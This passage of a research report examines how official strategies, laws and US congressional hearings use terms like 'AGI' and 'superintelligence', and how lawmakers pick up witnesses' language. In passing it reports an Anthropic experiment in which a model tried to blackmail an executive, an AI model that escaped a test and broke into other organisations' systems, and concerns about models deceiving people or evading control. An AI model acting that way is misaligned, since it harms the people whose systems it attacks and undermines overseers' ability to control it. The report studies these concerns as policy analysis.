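The best guide to what "SI" means in a document is who wrote it, because the order binds only the executive branch. California's governor has told state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence", whatever the federal government calls it. Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to use "SI" only for models near or past the threshold of superintelligence. If he is right, "SI" will refer to any AI in a federal agency report, but to something close to the older sense of superintelligence in a congressional hearing.

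### General-purpose AI in Europe

European texts contain another phrase that looks like AGI. The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The models behind today's chatbots meet this definition, which doesn't require them to match people at any task. The Act uses the phrase throughout, so adding "general-purpose AI" to a search list for AGI would produce many false matches.

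A search that leaves out "general-purpose AI" would also miss relevant passages in the Act. Its recitals, the numbered paragraphs that explain its purpose, mention models that copy themselves or train other models, and problems of control when a system departs from human intent. These passages concern the most capable general-purpose models, whose providers have extra duties under the Act. A study should therefore search for the phrase, report the results separately from those for AGI, and read the recitals. Matches for the abbreviation GPAI need checking because it also stands for the Global Partnership on AI, an international body.

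### One Chinese term, two English counts

Translators can render the Chinese expression *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", because *tongyong* can mean "general" or "in general use". Chinese writers use the expression both for machines that match people and for large models that can do many jobs. Some Chinese translations of the EU's AI Act use it for "general-purpose AI", so an English translation of a Chinese article about the Act could wrongly refer to EU rules for AGI.

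In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and preventing its risks. The next month Beijing's city government published measures to promote it. Suppose a collection of Chinese documents contains 40 passages with the expression (an invented number). The search list finds all 40 if the translator writes "artificial general intelligence". It finds none if the translator writes "general-purpose AI" or "general artificial intelligence", a common and fairly literal rendering that puts the words in a different order. If the researchers use translation software that starts to render the expression differently between 2023 and 2026, the count will show a trend caused by the software.

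Researchers can address this by searching for the Chinese characters and coding each passage by its content. Suppose 12 of the 40 passages describe human-level or brain-like machines, 20 describe large models and their uses, and 8 are unclear. Researchers would then report between 12 and 20 references to AGI in the strong sense, and print the original wording so that others can check it.

Beijing's measures show why the coding is difficult, because no single English translation of *tongyong rengong zhineng* fits the whole document. "General-purpose AI" suits much of the text, which is about computing power, data and large models. But the term sounds like AGI where the measures encourage research into new paths to it, such as brain-inspired AI and embodied AI, which learns through a body like a robot's.

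Chinese intentions can be read in two ways. The first is that the state is pursuing AGI in the full sense. The evidence is that the party leadership endorsed the aim, cities have funded institutes to work on it, and Chinese scientists openly discuss human-level machines. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have argued along these lines and warned that Americans who watch only China's chatbots may miss the other routes to AGI its laboratories are trying.

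On the other reading, Beijing mainly wants useful AI throughout the economy. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 supports this reading. Its headline targets are more than 70% adoption of new intelligent devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A country could meet these targets with models much weaker than AGI.

The second reading fits the published national targets better. But a government can spread current models while funding research on future ones, and the Politburo's sentence, which comes with no definition, office or budget, is compatible with both readings. It can't prove that China has decided to race for AGI, and anyone who cites it as proof should say who translated it.

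### The Athens study of official documents

*AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge* (Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the Athens University of Economics and Business, examines AI policy in 11 countries and the EU, along with texts from several international organisations. One of its main findings is that none of these countries' official AI documents addresses AGI.

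The paper's word counts can't support that finding because "AGI" was not among the ten keywords counted: risk, trustworthiness, privacy, reliability, intellectual property, safe, secure, liability, ethic and explainable. The finding therefore has to rest on the authors' reading of the documents. They may have read carefully, but a reader can't check an absence without knowing which terms they looked for and in which languages.

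The finding is wrong about the countries. Britain's 2021 strategy names AGI as a long-term risk and assigns related work to an office. The paper's account of Britain covers later texts, the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 and a bill on AI regulation in the House of Lords. The finding could still be right about the documents in the sample, which is a much narrower claim. For China, whether it is right also depends on the translation.

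The sample mixes strategies with laws and agency guidance. The EU's entry in the counts is the AI Act, and the paper's summary of US policy covers White House guidance on how agencies should manage risky AI systems. Such laws and guidance deal mostly with products that people can already buy and use. Strategies look further ahead, so one would expect AGI to come up there. If ten laws and two strategies all omit it, the laws add very little evidence.

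Some of the texts are also very short. The paper gives each keyword as a percentage of all words, so a document's length can be estimated. China's figures are 0.046%, 0.093% and 0.139%, which fit one, two and three occurrences in about 2,150 words. A single short text therefore seems to represent China, and "risk" appears in it once. A declaration adopted in Belgrade comes to about 790 words. Russia is in the sample but has no row in the keyword table. The paper describes China's regulation as focused on national security, yet China scores zero for "secure", probably because the search didn't match "security".

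The study would be simple to repeat. Researchers would choose one current strategy and one security document per country, search them in their original languages for "AGI" and its near-synonyms, and publish a list of the texts with their dates and lengths. They would put laws in a separate table.

### What silence can mean

Officials may leave AGI out of a strategy because they don't believe in it. The best evidence for this is their own statements. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, was one of three officials who signed the introduction to the AI Action Plan. In August 2025, a few weeks after its release, he wrote online that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had proved wrong. Disbelief is therefore a good explanation for AGI's absence from the plan, at least for Sacks.

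Governments may also be keeping their views secret. The October 2024 memorandum had a classified annex, and the annual threat assessment is only an unclassified summary. Outsiders can't read the classified parts, but they can look for traces such as an unexplained budget line, a closed hearing or a new office with a vague name. When no such trace exists, secrecy is a poor explanation for an omission, because it could explain any omission.

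Drafters often use terms other than "AGI". Between 2023 and 2026, US presidents' orders and memoranda referred to the most capable systems as "dual-use foundation models", "frontier AI" and "covered frontier models". The first term comes from Biden's October 2023 order, whose definition included models that might evade human control through deception. Trump rescinded that order on his first day back in office, but Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in his own June 2026 order resemble it. The newer order's text in Federal Register (2026) uses the term "advanced AI", and the Congressional Research Service explains that it expands voluntary security oversight of such models without requiring licences. A search for "AGI" could also miss the warning in a Chinese standards committee's 2024 AI safety framework about systems that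 might copy themselves, seek power and try to take control from people.

Finally, a document may omit AGI because it is old. The Biden administration published its strategy in October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, and it remained current for three years, so its omission of AGI doesn't show what officials thought in 2025. Age is only a partial explanation, though, because the British sentence on AGI is even older.

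When several of these explanations are possible, leaving AGI out of a strategy is only weak evidence that officials don't expect it soon. Suppose, using invented figures, that officials who expect AGI soon would name it in a public strategy 40% of the time, and officials who don't would name it 5% of the time. If the chance that they expect it is 50% before the document is read, finding the term raises that chance to 89%, while not finding it lowers it only to 39%. Its absence would be stronger evidence in a document where officials who expect AGI soon could hardly avoid mentioning it, such as a strategy devoted to the risks of frontier AI.

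Omissions in several strategies are weaker evidence if the same people edited them. Three strategies that don't mention AGI would lower the chance to about 20% if separate groups of officials had chosen their words independently. If one White House office edited all three, they provide little more evidence than a single omission, and the chance stays near 39%.

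## Tracing the words from witnesses to lawmakers

Readers can seldom tell who put a term into a national strategy. Hearings are easier to study because transcripts list who spoke and in what order. Researchers can therefore look for uptake, which is a lawmaker's or official's use of a term or claim after encountering it in someone else's speech or writing.

### Establishing who used a term first

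For each hearing, a researcher can work through four steps:

1. List every speaker's first use of each term, in order, with the line number.
2. For each member on the list, find out who had used the term earlier, either aloud or in written testimony.
3. Search the member's own earlier speeches, posts and bills. A member who was already saying "AGI" in March did not learn it from a witness in June.
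4. Search for later uses on occasions when no such witness was present.

The second step includes written testimony because House committees usually post it a day ahead, so a member's opening statement can echo a witness who hasn't spoken yet. Members and witnesses also meet in private. At the hearing of 25 June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi retold a story about the diary of Jack Clark, a witness, and said that Clark had told it "in a previous meeting". So "independent" below means only that a use doesn't seem to come from the testimony.

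The speaker labels also need checking. The preliminary transcript of that hearing attributes both a question about foreign data centres and its answer to Representative Dusty Johnson, though the answer evidently came from a witness.

### The hearing of 25 June 2025

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party heard three witnesses that morning. Clark co-founded Anthropic. Mark Beall, who helped launch the Pentagon's AI centre, works for the AI Policy Network, which advocates safeguards on powerful AI. Thomas Mahnken runs a defence think tank. Sixteen members attended and 14 spoke.

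By hand count, the eight search terms appear 23 times in the June transcript, the same total as in the "Shaping Tomorrow" hearing that September. Witnesses accounted for 15 of the September uses. In June, four members used the terms 16 times in all, and Beall used them seven times. A fifth member, Nathaniel Moran, raised a closely related subject without using them.

| Member | Term or claim | Who had used it earlier | Classification | Later acts |
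|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthi | AGI, with his own definition | no witness | independent | unknown |
| Dunn | "the AGI world" | Krishnamoorthi and Beall | possible echo | unknown |
| Torres | the first country to reach ASI will dominate | Beall used the term but didn't make the claim | term a possible echo, claim independent | unknown |
| Tokuda | ASI is an existential threat | Beall, whom she credits | echo | unknown |
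| Moran | AI will soon do its own research | no witness aloud | independent | an op-ed and two bills |

The "unknown" entries should stay until someone has searched those members' later speeches and bills, because one hearing can't show whether a word lasted.

Krishnamoorthi played his film clip and defined AGI before any witness spoke. The written statements by Beall and Clark don't contain "AGI", so he can't have taken the term from them. He was already working on his AGI Safety Act, so his office had presumably been using the term for some time. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by the blogger thezvi, complains that the clip wasn't from *The Matrix*, the film Krishnamoorthi named. If so, that is one more sign that no expert supplied the example. Whether he introduced the bill, and how its text defines AGI, still need to be checked.

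Representative Jill Tokuda provides the clearest example of a lawmaker picking up a witness's language. She told Beall that his testimony made clear that superintelligence was "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". Beall (2025) used "existential" three times in his written testimony, including in a warning of "existential risk with ASI", but he never said the word aloud. When he spoke, he softened the warning to "potential catastrophic issues". Tokuda or an aide had therefore probably read the written version, a connection that a study of the transcript alone would miss.

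Tokuda also changed what she borrowed from Beall, who had warned of a crisis if any nation developed superintelligence. She described a threat that already exists. She then added that AGI is a precursor to that risk, a point she credited to "many experts" and that doesn't appear in Beall's statement. A single speaking turn can therefore contain both borrowed language and material from somewhere else.

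Representative Ritchie Torres used Beall's term for nearly the opposite purpose. Beall had written that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". Torres wanted the United States to win it with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, a comparison the US-China commission had made in its November 2024 report. Coders should therefore record separately whether a speaker adopts a term and whether they adopt the claim made with it.

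Members' own attributions can be wrong. Representative Zach Nunn credited the panel with comparing AI to the Manhattan Project, but Torres had brought up the comparison, and Clark had called it partly a "dis-analogy".

The topic of automated AI research passed from a lawmaker to the witnesses when Moran asked how the United States could harness it while keeping China from doing the same. No witness had raised this aloud, although Clark's written appendix describes tests of how much AI models can speed up the training of other models. Clark and Beall then both discussed it, and Beall called an AGI-level system that builds its own successors "the very clear red line".

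Moran returned to the subject later in *Open the pod bay doors, Congress*, an op-ed for The Hill that cites the AI Action Plan of July 2025. He asked when a system's self-improvement should attract regulators' attention, and wrote of models that might "design and train their own successors". He may have picked up the word "successors" from the witnesses, since they had talked about successors at the hearing and he hadn't. This is weak evidence, because the word is common in discussions of AI. Neither the op-ed nor his question at the hearing mentions AGI.

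Rep. Nathaniel Moran introduced two bills in the summer of 2026. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from his office, describes the first, which would require developers to report, among other things, evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI. The second is the shutdown bill he introduced with Ted Lieu. Beall publicly endorsed both, so he and Moran, or at least their offices, probably stayed in contact after the hearing. A member's actions in a witness's absence may therefore still reflect that witness's influence.

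### How invitations change the count

The number of witnesses testifying to Congress on AI rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023 and was 102 in 2025, and a growing share came from companies. Stanford HAI found that industry's share rose from 13% in the 115th Congress (2017–2018) to 37% in the 119th, which began in 2025. Over the same period, government's share fell from 35% to 10% and universities' share fell from 26% to 15%. The "other" category, which includes civil society and nonprofit organisations, is slightly larger than industry at 38%, although Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group.

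Inviting more witnesses can raise the count of AGI terms even if nobody's views or habits change. Suppose one witness in ten says "AGI" (an invented rate). About two of 18 witnesses would then say it, and about 13 of 131. Larger panels also raise the share of hearings that contain the term. At the same rate, at least one witness would say "AGI" in an average of 27% of hearings with three witnesses and 47% of hearings with six.

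The mix of witnesses also affects how often the term appears. Suppose that 30% of industry witnesses say "AGI" but only 10% of all others do (also invented). With industry's old share of 13%, about 12.6 witnesses in every 100 would say it. With the new share of 37%, 17.4 would, an increase of more than a third. Researchers can remove this effect by reporting a separate rate for each type of witness.

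The June hearing shows that industry witnesses do not necessarily use the term more. Clark (2025) never mentions AGI or superintelligence in *Testimony of Jack Clark*. He wrote of "powerful AI", compared it to a country of geniuses in a data centre, and thought that companies could build it by late 2026 or early 2027. That is close to a forecast of AGI, but a search for either term would miss it. Beall repeated the phrase about geniuses, but no member did. Thezvi thought Clark was holding back what he knew, and a company that wants to influence a committee focused on China may well choose its words carefully. If the committee had invited only Clark and Mahnken, the witnesses' total would probably have been zero.

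Members' existing views can also influence who is invited. Committees choose their witnesses, so a chair who worries about superintelligence can invite someone to explain it, and the testimony will seem to have caused the worry. The same witness may also speak at several events. In April 2026 Beall was among the experts at a meeting of House members where, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Min, Representative Eli Crane asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". A study that treated the June hearing and this meeting as independent sources of such talk would count Beall twice.

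Researchers can separately count members' uses of "AGI" at hearings where no witness used the term, in speech or in writing. If those uses rise too, invitations to people who say "AGI" can't fully explain the increase.

### Finding copied wording

Software can search for uptake by looking for shared word sequences. It breaks each passage into every run of, for example, five consecutive words, then divides the number of sequences that both passages contain by the number that appear in either. Suppose one passage has 40 different sequences, another has 60, and they share 20 (invented numbers). Together they contain 40 + 60 − 20 = 80, so

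*similarity = 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25*

The similarity score can be low even when a short passage is copied in full into a much longer one. If a speaker inserts someone else's 25-sequence sentence into a speech of 1,000 sequences, the similarity is only 0.025. Reporting the share of the shorter passage that reappears in the longer one, which is 100% here, helps reveal the copying.

Beall's *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025), a speech he gave on 31 May, provides a real example in a 29-word sentence about Chinese military researchers who buy and steal American technology. The same sentence is in his written testimony, so the similarity is 1. When he delivered it to the committee, he made three changes: he added "the", replaced "researchers" with "can" and dropped "then". Each version has 25 sequences and they share 14, so the score falls to 14 ÷ 36, or 0.39. *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other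 Political Texts* (2016) uses an edit-distance method, which counts the fewest changes needed to turn one text into the other. It would count only three changes in 29 words and treat the sentences as nearly identical.

The method can also reveal sources other than the witnesses. Nunn warned that the Chinese company Zhipu wanted to lock "Chinese systems and standards into emerging markets before the West". OpenAI had no witness at the hearing, but Transformer's newsletter for that week quotes a piece by its global affairs team that contains the same eight words from "Chinese" to "before", which make four shared sequences. The match is good evidence of a connection but not of its direction, because Nunn's office could have read the piece, or both could have drawn on an earlier text.

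A search for shared five-word sequences misses paraphrases. Tokuda's sentence on superintelligence shares no such sequence with Beall's written testimony, so the similarity is zero even though she named him as her source. Stock phrases also produce false matches. Mahnken and Clark both thanked the "members of the committee" for "the opportunity to" speak or appear, and those greetings alone share six sequences. Software can reduce these false matches by ignoring sequences that occur in many transcripts.

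Researchers developed much of this work for bills, where copying is easier to recognise. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) describes the established approach of collecting model bills written by organisations and searching for their wording in a large body of legislation. It also proposes giving a language model a tool that searches by meaning. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) trained software on 4,721 pairs of legislative texts that people had sorted into five classes, partly because bills that look different can come from the same policy idea.

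A search by meaning might well have connected Tokuda to Beall, but it would also connect people who reached similar views separately. That is a serious drawback here because thousands of people have called superintelligence an existential threat. A rare phrase is better evidence of a source, so a researcher could search members' later remarks for "humanity against time," which Beall used in both his speech and his testimony to describe the race to superintelligence.

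### When the same news reaches everyone

A witness and a lawmaker may use the same words because both read the same story. In June 2025 Krishnamoorthi displayed a report from the previous month that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI. Minutes later Beall mentioned AI developers who buy remote bunkers, and noted that Krishnamoorthi had brought it up. Beall's written testimony already mentioned bunkers, and he had used almost the same line in his 31 May speech. Most likely, both men had seen press reports, although the transcript alone suggests that Beall was echoing Krishnamoorthi.

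Anthropic's research reached the hearing in a similar way. Clark described an experiment in which the company's model tried to blackmail an executive, and Representative Neal Dunn asked about it afterwards. But Dunn said he had read about the experiment in one of Clark's newsletters, so he probably would have known about it even if Clark hadn't mentioned it in his testimony.

The subject was also in the news. Transformer took the hearing as a sign that Washington was beginning to pay attention to AGI, and pointed to recent warnings about AI by Pete Buttigieg, Senator Chris Murphy and the founders of Axios. Any of these could have influenced members who never read Beall's statement.

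Product launches can have the same effect. Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders announced his proposed ban on the day OpenAI released its Astra model. If a witness and a senator had both mentioned superintelligence at a hearing a week later, the launch could have prompted both. Dates can rule out some explanations, though. The launch is unlikely to have prompted Sanders's proposal, because his staff would have needed to prepare it beforehand.

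A better test compares members who attended a hearing with similar members who didn't, since both groups see the same news. In an invented example, 16 members attend, and a researcher matches each with an absent member of the same party who had talked about AI roughly as often. Three members of each group had used "superintelligence" in the six months before the hearing. In the six months after, nine attendees and seven absent members use it.

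| | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended | 3 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 6 |
| Did not attend | 3 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 4 |

The increase among those who attended is six, but four of the six would probably have happened without the hearing. The hearing might explain the other two, but they may also be due to chance, since a gap at least as large as nine to seven would occur about 72% of the time if the groups were equally likely to use the word. A study would need to combine many hearings to detect an effect of this size.

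The comparison has other weaknesses. Members who choose to attend may already be more interested in the topic, so a better comparison group is members of the same committee who missed the hearing because of a scheduling conflict. Absent members and their aides can also read the testimony or watch the video, which would make the hearing's effect look smaller than it was.

Moran's bills show why a comparison group is useful. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) cites the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face and the hacking abilities of two Anthropic models as the reasons for the shutdown bill. Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, who weren't at the June 2025 hearing, introduced a bill to monitor how well AI systems can do AI research. Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce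 the Risk of Superintelligent AI* also refers to an AI system that had escaped from a test and broken into another organisation's systems. Members could evidently propose such a bill without having heard Beall and Clark at the hearing, so Moran might have done so too. But he had asked about automated research a year before the break-in, so it can't explain how he became interested in the subject.

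## Telling a changed perception of threat from borrowed words

Jill Tokuda took a claim about superintelligence from Mark Beall's testimony, but that doesn't settle whether she now fears superintelligence. To find out, a researcher has to list the other reasons a politician might repeat the claim, then look for evidence that fits one reason better than the rest.

### Four explanations for the same speeches

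| Explanation for a rise in AGI talk | What else should be true if it is right |
|---|---|
| Changed belief | speakers voice the same fear in private, rank AI above older worries and accept costs to act on it |
| Fashion | use rises and falls with the news, and speakers attach no particular demand to it |
| Electoral or lobbying advantage | use follows polls, donations or local interests, and stops in front of audiences who dislike it |
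| An old goal in new words | the speaker wanted the same policy before anyone in Congress said "AGI" |

The last explanation is the easiest to check because old speeches and bills are public. Suppose a senator called for limits on chip sales to China in 2022 because of missiles, and calls for the same limits in 2026 because of AGI. The senator may be sincere, since a new danger can be a further reason for an old policy. But the speech isn't evidence of changed belief, because the senator already wanted the limits and would have called for them anyway. A call for limits on American developers as well would be harder to explain by rivalry with China.

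### Costly signals

Talk reveals little when it is as easy for insincere speakers as for sincere ones. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways leaders can make a threat or promise believable to other states. They can sink costs by doing something expensive straight away, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands with a public commitment that voters will punish them for abandoning. In the paper's mathematical model, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although that creates a greater risk of war.

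The same reasoning applies to a lawmaker. Suppose that action on superintelligence is worth 10 points to a senator who fears it and 3 points to one who only wants publicity (invented values). A social media post costs 1 point, so both senators write one and nobody can tell them apart. Backing a bill that infuriates a major donor costs 6, and only the frightened senator will do it. An act separates the two when

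*value to an insincere speaker < cost < value to a sincere speaker*

At a cost of 12 neither senator would act, so the lack of a costly act doesn't prove indifference.

Outsiders often misjudge how much a statement will hurt the politician who makes it. An attack on technology companies may hurt a member whose district depends on them and help one whose voters distrust them. Axios took Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence as a sign that he sees an audience that wants much more aggressive policy. If he is right, the proposal may have won him more support than it lost him. Fearon also left unexplained why the logic that rules out bluffing in his model, though it seems plausible, doesn't hold in every real case.

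### What officials say behind closed doors

Historians of the Vietnam War have faced a similar problem. American leaders kept comparing Vietnam with Korea and with Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler in 1938. They may have used these comparisons to decide what to do, or only to sell a decision they had already made. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, argues that the comparisons guided decisions. He interviewed senior officials, read declassified records, and listed the ten analogies they used most in public and, separately, the ten they used most in private.

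One of his examples comes from a closed National Security Council meeting on 21 July 1965 about whether to send 100,000 troops. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to South Vietnam, asked, "Can't we see the similarity to our own indolence at Munich?" Lodge had no voters to impress in that room, but George Ball had just argued against sending the troops, so Lodge may have been using Munich to win over his colleagues.

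Khong therefore also compared the lessons of each analogy with the option President Johnson chose. Officials learned from Korea that they should resist a communist attack, but that pushing too far could bring China into the war. Those lessons fit Johnson's decision to escalate gradually when he had harsher options.

Both tests apply to AGI. Private records would show whether a committee chair who warns of AGI on television also raises it in emails to staff. The policy test checks whether the details of what someone demands fit the fear they state. Someone who fears losing control of AI systems has reason to want shutdown requirements and limits on automated AI research at American companies. If a member talks about loss of control but asks only for stricter chip export controls, fear of China would better explain the request.

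### How leaders and intelligence agencies judge a threat

Keren Yarhi-Milo studied how officials form such beliefs in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) and in the book that followed, *Knowing the Adversary*. She used interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents to examine how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged Soviet intentions and how British officials judged Hitler's. Her proposal that leaders and intelligence agencies pay attention to different things fitted the evidence best. It did better than explanations based on the rival's military strength or on its costly actions, such as invasions and arms treaties.

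Leaders trusted vivid information, especially their impressions from meeting the other side, and tended to see what they expected. Private meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev did much to change Reagan's view of the Soviet Union. Neville Chamberlain and his colleagues relied on Hitler's personal assurances. Intelligence agencies preferred what they were good at counting. Britain's military chiefs inferred Germany's plans from the pace of its rearmament, and in April 1938 estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942.

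Costly actions didn't persuade everyone. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan drastically changed Jimmy Carter's beliefs, but his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still saw the Soviets as merely opportunistic.

These findings make sudden alarm about AI harder to dismiss. Leaders often change their minds over a single vivid event, so a lawmaker who becomes frightened after one researcher resigns may really have changed their view of the threat. Whether the alarm lasts is better evidence of such a change than how quickly it came.

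They also give a reason to expect lawmakers and intelligence agencies to differ. Agencies can count chips and data centres but can't directly observe an intention to build AGI. A threat assessment that mentions only China's computing power may therefore reflect the agencies' habits, whatever the president believes. Yarhi-Milo also noticed circular reasoning in the American estimates. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to predict Soviet forces, then used the predicted forces to infer intentions. An analyst could easily repeat the mistake by assuming that China wants AGI, classing its chip purchases as an AGI programme, and citing the purchases as proof of the aim.

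Her cases all concern rival governments, so they apply most directly to fear of a Chinese AGI. Officials who fear the AI system itself have no foreign leader to meet, though a demonstration or a break-in by AI agents might affect them in a similar way. Her study can't show whether they would.

### Whether the audience accepts the claim

Securitization theory, a different body of research, treats a threat as something that speakers and their audiences establish together. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out its best-known version in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, a speaker presents an issue as a threat to survival to justify measures outside normal politics. According to *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, the three hold that this succeeds "only if and when the audience accepts it as such".

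The review finds the test of acceptance vague. One scholar suggested using a change of policy as the sign of acceptance, but policies can change a little or a lot. The review also separates moral support from a formal mandate. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, Tony Blair lacked the public's support but won the vote in Parliament.

A researcher should name the audience whose consent the speaker needs. A House member who wants an emergency AI law needs the Speaker of the House to schedule it and a majority to pass it, so approval from a million online readers is not enough. For a claim aimed abroad, the audience may be foreign companies. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, observes that American warnings about Europe's dependence on Chinese AI hardware will work only if Europeans accept them, and that good experience with the equipment may influence them more than the warnings do.

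Acceptance doesn't always reflect belief, because a legislator can grant emergency powers to please a party leader. This test is therefore better evidence of decisions than of beliefs.

### Indicators, and where to find them

| Indicator | Points to changed belief | Points to borrowed words | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public and private consistency | the same fear in both settings | dismissal in private | interviews now, minutes and emails much later |
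| Ranking | AI displaces an older priority | AI joins a long list | public agendas, strategies and floor schedules |
| Intelligence tasking | agencies receive new questions about AGI | no new questions | reporting requirements in public laws, but most detail is secret |
| Spending | money or staff move from other work | old budget lines get new names | public budgets, except for classified programmes |
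| Personal cost | the speaker defies a party, a donor or an earlier position | every statement pleases the usual supporters | votes and donations are public, private pressure is not |
| Persistence | the speaker returns to the subject in a quiet week | statements stop when coverage does | public, after several months |

Persistence and ranking are the most useful for someone without access to archives. Evidence for the first row is the hardest to get, because members of Congress own their office papers and need never release them. Interviews can supply some of it, but people tend to remember their earlier views as closer to their present ones than they were, so it helps to ask for a dated record, such as a memo or a calendar entry.

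Researchers should decide what evidence would count against their explanation before they examine the record. Otherwise, they can take a member's silence as proof of indifference in one study and of secrecy in another.

### Congress in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, announced that he had quit. He wrote that AI's developers earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that Coxon gave up his equity in the company and that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, then called for urgent action. Its opening sentence puts the danger "in the next decade", which moves the date from about 2030 to 2036, so a coder should take the timeline from Coxon's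 post.

Coxon gave up equity, which is a sunk cost. The strength of that signal depends on what the shares were worth and how many he could have kept after only four months. It is evidence about his beliefs, not those of the lawmakers who repeated his warning, because they made no such sacrifice.

Some lawmakers were worried before Coxon gave his warning, so it can't have caused their concern. Sanders had announced his ban five days earlier, on 3 September, and Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had introduced their shutdown bill in the summer. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a subcommittee discussion in April that drew far less attention. Representative Maxwell Frost said there that he had no faith in Congress to set sensible limits, and imagined that in ten years "the house is on fire". Dave Min feared a revolution if lawmakers didn't prepare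 for AI's effects. Other members worried about energy use, pornographic fakes and government data.

A study of the episode should therefore look for members who had not raised the danger before. In an invented example, 40 members called for action that week, and 26 of them had described a similar danger before. Five of the other 14 raised it again by December, in weeks without a major AI story. On the public record, only those five may have changed their minds lastingly, compared with the 40 in the headlines.

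#### What leaders did with their time

With four working days left before House members went home to campaign, Speaker Mike Johnson scheduled a narrow bill on data centres and nothing broader on AI. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) quotes him warning that an emergency session to regulate AI would mean that "we will lose the race to China". He wanted Congress to meet with AI executives instead. By the securitization test, the warning about AI had failed to persuade Johnson, who controlled the schedule and was making his own security claim about China.

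Four days was too little time to pass a major law even if leaders were worried, so the schedule is only moderate evidence that they weren't. Representative Joe Morelle said that AI should be a top priority in the next Congress, and many Democrats spoke of acting in 2027 if they won a majority. A party that doesn't control the agenda can easily make such promises. Democrats won both chambers in November, so from January researchers can compare the promises with the committees Democrats create and the floor time they give to AI.

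Few of the September statements carried an obvious political risk for the speaker. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, accused the Trump administration of looking the other way, a charge that could help his party in the election seven weeks later. Representative Anna Paulina Luna risked slightly more when she called for a special session, because it put her at odds with Johnson, her own party's Speaker.

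Schumer also demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier AI, China's access to advanced chips, and AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure. This is closer to intelligence tasking, but the request alone is weak evidence of a changed perception of threat. The questions that senators asked at such a briefing would be better evidence.

#### "I think he's wrong"

A senior Democrat on a House or Senate committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported a proposed select committee on AI because it could "do that work for me" and spare the member's staff from learning the subject.

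If that committee comes to a vote, this lawmaker's "yes" will look like acceptance of the warning, but the lawmaker would be supporting a formal mandate without believing the warning. Counting votes for the committee would therefore overstate the number of frightened members, though we can't tell by how much from one interview. An anonymous remark to a reporter also differs from a private record, since the speaker may hope to influence the story. Confidential interviews with a random sample of members would be more informative.

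#### After the first alarm

Attention to AI outlasted the first week. The Senate held its "Rogue AI" hearing at the end of September, the White House demanded outside safety audits later in the autumn, and Don Beyer and other members put forward their bill in early December.

These are better signs than posts written on the day of a resignation. They don't clearly pass the persistence test, because Congress had no quiet period that autumn in which its interest could have faded. In the week of the Sanders–Casar bill alone, China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington and Trump gave a speech on AI at the United Nations. The demand for audits also came from the administration, so it can't show what members of Congress believed.

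### A rival state, the companies or the systems?

Members who said "superintelligence" that month feared different things. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Like Johnson, he worried that China might win. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wanted an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards. He saw China as a necessary partner against a danger both countries face.

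Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", so he feared the companies' conduct as well as the systems they were building. Sanders shared both fears and objected to leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". He has attacked concentrated corporate power for decades, so that part of his message expresses an old goal in new words.

The details of his bill are harder to explain that way. Roll Call reports that it would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. It would also ban systems with warning signs, including the ability to deceive people, to change their own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to approve advanced systems before their release and work with the State Department towards an international ban. Seeking a worldwide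 ban makes more sense if he fears the technology itself, since someone who wanted only to weaken big companies could have proposed a tax or a break-up.

The codebook used earlier for hearings has no code for fear of the developers, and coding the September speeches requires one. Without it, a coder would have to put complaints about reckless companies under "other harm" or under the AI system. The second choice would exaggerate how many members fear that machines will escape control.

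### Hype or awakening?

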